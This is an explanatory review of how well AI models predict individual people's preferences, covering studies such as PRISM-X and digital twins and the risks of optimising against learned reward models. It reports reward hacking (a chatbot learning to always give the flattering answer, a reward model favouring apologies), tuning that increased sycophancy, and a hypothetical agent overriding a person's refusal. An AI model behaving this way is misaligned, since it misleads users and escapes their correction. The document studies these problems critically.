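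A predictor that perfectly matches one kind of label may not match another. Participants expressed their preferences through choices, rankings, ratings and how much they would hypothetically pay for a subscription. On average, different measures gave the same top model about 65% of the time. Explicit measures matched behaviour, such as which model people spoke to first or wrote to most, in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% for random picks among four models. Behaviour is hard to interpret because someone might write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them. A claim that a predictor matches a person should therefore specify whether it matches their ratings, choices or behaviour.

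### Knowing the person

People share many preferences, so a model can predict an individual quite well without knowing anything about them. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, age at death, work, family and much else. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, without any information about the individual respondents:

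| What the researchers compared with a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| **Another person's choice** | 61% |
| **GPT-5.4, answering directly** | 66% |
| **GPT-5.4, after reasoning** | 68% |
| **The same person's choice four weeks later** | 74% |

The study reports these results as correlations of 0.22, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.49. When choices split evenly between two options, the correlation is the share of answers that match minus the share that differ.

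The model matched a person's choices more often than another person did because it mostly sided with the majority. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the more popular story in a pair gets 71% of choices on average. If every pair split 71 to 29, two people would make the same choice 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of the time, while a predictor that always picked the popular story would be right 71% of the time. Two people agree less often because either may have minority tastes or choose carelessly. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% after reasoning.

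Raw agreement can therefore be high even when the model has no information about the individuals whose judgements it predicts. Dividing such a model's 68% agreement by people's 74% consistency with themselves gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.91. Predicting someone's judgements better than another person would is similarly weak evidence that a model has learned that individual's preferences. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each person's demographic details and answers to eight questions about their attitudes, its predictions did not meaningfully improve. Eight answers may have been too few, or the model may have failed to use them well.

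The *PRISM-X* simulator results also look different when compared with a baseline that makes the same prediction for everyone. Participants' odds of ranking the personally tuned model first were about 1.7 times their odds of ranking the off-the-shelf model first. The ratio was about 1.6 for the model tuned on pooled ratings and 0.8 for the prompted model. These figures imply that always naming the personally tuned model as the favourite would be right about a third of the time. If the same odds apply to the rest of the ranking, giving everyone the same overall order would score a tau of about 0.22. The simulator that was given people's conversations did no better than this on the full ranking, though it identified more favourites correctly. The simulator that held its own conversations did worse on the full ranking and about equally well on favourites.

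The human ratings in *PRISM-X* are more direct evidence of what personal data adds. Participants rated the personally tuned model 5.8 points above the off-the-shelf model on a 100-point scale. They rated the model tuned on pooled ratings 4.3 points above the off-the-shelf model, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general liked. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found no benefit from personal data when they predicted held-out preferences in PRISM. One shared reward model was right 77.9% of the time, while the best personal method was right 74.3% of the time. The personal methods had only about 15 preferences from each new person to learn from.

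A predictor can even reproduce an experiment's average result without predicting who responds in which way. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined digital twins of 2,058 people, each based on answers to a survey of more than 500 questions. They compared twins with people in 12 behavioural experiments, each with two conditions. To remove the average effect of the conditions, they calculated

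$$\rho_T=\operatorname{Corr}\big(Y-\mathbb E[Y\mid T],\ \hat Y-\mathbb E[\hat Y\mid T]\big)$$

Here *Y* is a person's answer, *Ŷ* is the twin's answer and *T* is the condition. Each term in brackets is how far an answer lies above or below the average for its condition. A high correlation means that people who answered unusually high or low for their condition tended to have twins that did the same.

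In an experiment on framing, where a change in wording affects people's choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for the twins. The correlation was only 0.003, even though the two effects look like a successful replication. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction, so matching the average effect and achieving a higher correlation don't imply each other.

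Wang and colleagues then asked whether the twins could make up for a shortage of human participants. Their method corrects the twins' average errors using the people who did take part, then uses the twins' predictions for others to make the estimate more precise. If a study planned *N*<sub>0</sub> participants and recruited *n*, the twins can make up the loss only if

$$\rho_T^2>1-\frac{n}{N_0}$$

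A study whose sample is 10% too small needs a correlation of at least 0.316 to make up the shortfall, and none of the 12 experiments reached that. At the experiments' actual sizes, the method failed in all 500 simulated attempts for each one. When the researchers assumed a much smaller study, it sometimes worked, but in at most 17.8% of attempts.

These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, which newer models have far surpassed, so the researchers also tested six models on Democrats' and Republicans' views of each other. This should be an easier test because the models were given each person's party. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22. Richer descriptions of people did not consistently help, and the largest reduction in the variance of an estimate was 6.9%. The results may be weak partly because a person's single answer in an experiment can be mostly noise. Either way, matching an average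 effect did not show that the twins could predict individuals' responses.

More data about group averages cannot solve this problem. Suppose half of all readers prefer science to finance, and half prefer tennis to chess. The science fans might all prefer tennis or all prefer chess, and the two percentages would be the same. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same shares. Its method trains a set of reward models whose disagreements match those shares. The set can represent a range of views, but it can't be used to tell which one a particular reader holds.

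A better test changes only the personal data, as He and colleagues did when they swapped in other people's examples. If the score barely falls, the predictor is relying mainly on what people have in common.

### New kinds of case

The Dutch panel study by Jia and colleagues tests whether what a model learns about a person transfers to new subjects and later times. On the repeated surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with background details such as age and income, and 53.1% when it also had the person's earlier answers to one-off surveys. Those earlier answers therefore helped the model predict answers on new subjects, but they added only 2.4 percentage points beyond the background details.

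The averages also don't show where the predictions failed. Models did best on questions that most people answered alike. They did worst on questions with varied answers and for people with unusual patterns of answers, which are the cases where an agent most needs to know the individual.

*PRISM-X* gives a more encouraging result. One of the four conversations was about emotional wellbeing, a subject the original PRISM study had not assigned, and the tuned models kept their advantage there. But the format was the same as in the other conversations, and most of the advantage came from pooled data. The result therefore suggests that general preferences about chatbot answers apply to a new subject, but it is much weaker evidence that one person's preferences do.

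Cases can be new in several ways, including their subject, question format, stakes and date. A predictor that succeeds on new subjects may still fail when the stakes are higher, for instance if someone is adventurous about dinner and cautious about a mortgage. Researchers can test each kind of change by leaving a whole category out of the elicitation and any tuning, then reporting the predictor's score on that category separately. Success on several very different categories is stronger evidence, though no set of tests can cover every situation an agent might meet.

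### Sharing the person's reasons

A predictor can match a person's choices without capturing the reasons for them. In *PRISM-X*, the odds that a participant would choose a model's first response were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters. A predictor that always picked the longest answer would therefore match many choices. But if a participant wanted useful detail, that predictor would fail when a chatbot padded its answers.

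Abdel Haq and colleagues could examine trade-offs directly because they had varied features of the life stories at random. They estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work, then did the same for GPT-5.4:

| | GPT-5.4, answering directly | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with people's choices** | 66% | 68% |
| **Value of a longer life, relative to income** | 45% higher than people's | 127% higher |
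| **Value of avoiding hardship, relative to income** | 31% lower than people's | 75% higher |

Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but moved its trade-offs further from people's. Only the 127% difference was statistically reliable, so the evidence for this pattern is limited. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may focus the model on the most noticeable features of a story, which would help it pick the more popular life but not weigh income against years.

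A predictor can get trade-offs wrong and still score well because many choices aren't close. Suppose a person would give up $2,000 of annual income for an extra year of life, and the predictor estimates $4,500. The prediction will still match the person's choice whenever the year costs less than $2,000 or more than $4,500. If a test includes few prices in between, the error will barely lower the score, but an agent using the predictor to negotiate a salary could make the same error repeatedly.

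To test whether a predictor has learned a person's reasons, researchers need cases in which competing explanations lead to different answers. They could offer the extra year for $3,000, or show a participant a long, padded answer beside a short, detailed one. Changing one feature at a time is especially informative because it shows whether the person and the predictor respond to the same change. The predictor's own explanation is weaker evidence because a model can write a plausible reason that did not determine its prediction.

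Abdel Haq and colleagues report results for the population as a whole, and say their study cannot reveal a specific individual's preferences. Estimating one person's trade-offs would take many more choices than the six or twelve that each participant made. Such an estimate would give some reason to trust the predictor in unfamiliar cases, because a predictor with the right trade-offs can apply them to untested combinations.

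### Optimising against a predictor

A held-out test usually samples ordinary cases, but an agent looks for the cases with the highest predicted scores. Suppose a news app has 10,000 articles and predicts a reader's preferences well, except on ten articles with sensational headlines. It gives these ten its highest scores, although the reader would hate them. A test on 100 randomly chosen articles has less than a 10% chance of including even one of them. But if the app recommends its ten top-scoring articles, the reader will hate them all.

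The same thing happens when a system generates answers instead of choosing from a list. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In ordinary data, apologies may often accompany acceptable answers, but training a model to maximise that reward favours apologies whether or not the model has made a mistake.

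*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents such a reward as a mixture of what people would truly accept, *q*, and an irrelevant feature, *s*:

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

Suppose *α* is 0.7 and a chatbot can give one of two answers. People would accept the honest one 80% of the time and the flattering one 50% of the time, and only the flattering one has the irrelevant feature (*s* = 1). The honest answer gets a reward of 0.56 and the flattering one 0.65. If the chatbot initially gives each answer half the time, people accept 65% of its answers. After it learns to maximise the reward, it always gives the flattering answer, and people accept 50%.

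Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, meaning that the optimised system does almost as well as the best possible one. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic distributions of test data for which the regret can still be large, because optimisation changes which cases come up. Researchers therefore can't tell from a test score that a predictor is safe to optimise unless they also know how the test cases relate to those that will come up during optimisation.

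An overall score can hide the errors that matter. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful data. The models then preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of held-out pairs, but their overall scores fell by less than 5.5 points. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem in a reward model that judges robots from images. The model's good average results hid failures on the cases that optimisation made more common.

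How much optimisation a reward model can support depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and *σ* is how much the true rewards vary. *K* measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its original behaviour. If a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, *K* is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The limit rises with *K* until *K* exceeds the logarithm on the right. Beyond that point, further optimisation risks lowering the true reward.

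Extra data helps slowly because of the logarithm. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward rose roughly in line with the square root of log *M*, which increases by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the "true" rewards, so researchers still need to test the relationship with people. They also need to test it for personal predictors, which may have only a few dozen labels from the person, far fewer than the smallest dataset here. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) raises the concern, though not as a finding, that reward models built from one user's limited feedback may be easier to exploit and may exaggerate that user's more extreme preferences.

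Rezk and colleagues tested whether more accurate personal reward models led to better outputs. Accuracy on held-out pairs was only weakly related to whether a model favoured the preferred answer when the reward guided its writing (tau between 0.08 and 0.31). They then had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points led to almost equally good titles. For the larger models, putting relevant examples in the prompt worked better than using a reward model. The largest model had seven billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current leading systems. They may also depend on the test used to measure accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on its test of personal preferences tracks output quality significantly better than accuracy on other benchmarks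 does.

A developer can reduce the danger by limiting how far the system searches, or by penalising options for which the predictor has little evidence, an approach that Liu and colleagues describe in their review of human feedback methods. The most direct test is to let the system search, then ask the person for new judgements of what it found before it acts. The developer has to repeat this test whenever the system searches more widely or gets new kinds of option. A shopping agent that passes with 20 products may fail with 20 million, because the larger catalogue gives it many more chances to find an item that the predictor overrates.

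### Judgement now, considered judgement and welfare

Asking people to judge the system's choices would not have exposed the main risk in *PRISM-X*, because the participants liked the results. GPT-5.4 assessed the conversations and scored the two tuned models 0.50 points higher than the other models for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, and 0.63 higher for behaving like a friend. Participants tended to give higher ratings when a model showed more of either trait. With answer length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. If that relationship is causal, the extra sycophancy raised the tuned models' ratings by about one point.

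A high rating records a person's judgement at the time. That can differ from their considered judgement, which they would reach with the relevant facts and time to think, and from their welfare, which is how well their life actually goes. Suppose a reader opens celebrity stories every night at eleven. A system that recommends what they are likely to choose tonight should offer another one. After seeing a list of everything they read last month, the reader might ask for fewer. Neither judgement settles whether fewer would be better for them, which depends on facts such as whether the stories make them lose sleep or are the most enjoyable part of their day.

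Ordinary held-out labels measure only what a person judges at the time. Delayed labels, given after the person has seen any facts they were missing, come closer to measuring their considered judgement. Assessing their welfare requires evidence about outcomes such as health, money, relationships and later regret, and a view of which outcomes matter. On some philosophical theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, perhaps after reflection. On others, it depends on how happy they are, or on goods such as friendship and knowledge that benefit them whether or not they want them. The same predictor could therefore serve someone well on one theory and badly on another.

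Observing what people do instead of asking them doesn't reliably show what they value either. Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that people may say relationships matter more than income and still choose the better-paid job. That choice might reflect what they really value, or they might come to regret it. People who value their lives highly may still forget to wear a seatbelt. A model that predicts such choices accurately could be reproducing people's lapses along with their preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet tell the two apart. They suggest testing models on decisions that have a known best answer but that people often get wrong.

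### Should current judgements be authoritative?

The strongest practical reason to defer to a person's current judgement is that somebody has to decide, and the person usually knows more about their own life than a developer does. An agent that overrides a "no" because it has calculated what the person would want on reflection is hard to correct, because it can dismiss the person's objections as further mistakes. Current judgements can also be observed, whereas nobody can collect a label from the fully informed version of a person. Anyone who claims to predict that version's judgements has to decide which facts count and how much reflection is enough.

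There is also a moral reason, since many people think that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes. If so, an agent may have a duty to obey someone even when it could predict their welfare better than they can. The participants in *PRISM-X* seemed to want this kind of control. On a 100-point acceptability scale, they gave an average of 74 to methods that personalise a chatbot from explicit judgements and stated preferences, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

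One reason not to defer to people's current judgements is that people judge quickly, overlook facts and respond to how a question is worded. Their own ratings and rankings also often disagree, so deferring to them still requires choosing between judgements. People also judge an answer before they have seen its consequences. Kirk and colleagues cite other research from 2026 in which sycophantic AI made people behave less helpfully towards others and repeated contact with friend-like AI could lead to emotional attachment. *PRISM-X* shows that tuning strengthened sycophantic and friend-like traits and that people rewarded them, but it did not measure these effects, so it does not show that the participants were harmed.

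Optimisation strengthens this objection. If a system earns approval by flattering people, their approval becomes worse evidence that the system is serving them, because the system partly produced it. In the human conversations in *PRISM-X*, a more sycophantic model turn predicted a slightly more sycophantic user turn next, and vice versa. Training on the resulting approval could strengthen this pattern, even if every prediction of that approval were correct.

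Much of the disagreement concerns two uses of a judgement, as permission and as evidence that something is good for the person. An agent can treat a refusal as final without assuming it is wise, and it can require approval for a purchase without taking that approval as proof that the purchase will help. If a choice looks like a mistake, the agent can point out the 14-hour layover and ask again, which lets the person reconsider and leaves the decision with them. This works less well for a news feed or a companion chatbot, where people make hundreds of small choices and rarely stop to approve the overall pattern. Developers of these systems would need to ask people periodically about that pattern and follow what happens to them over months.
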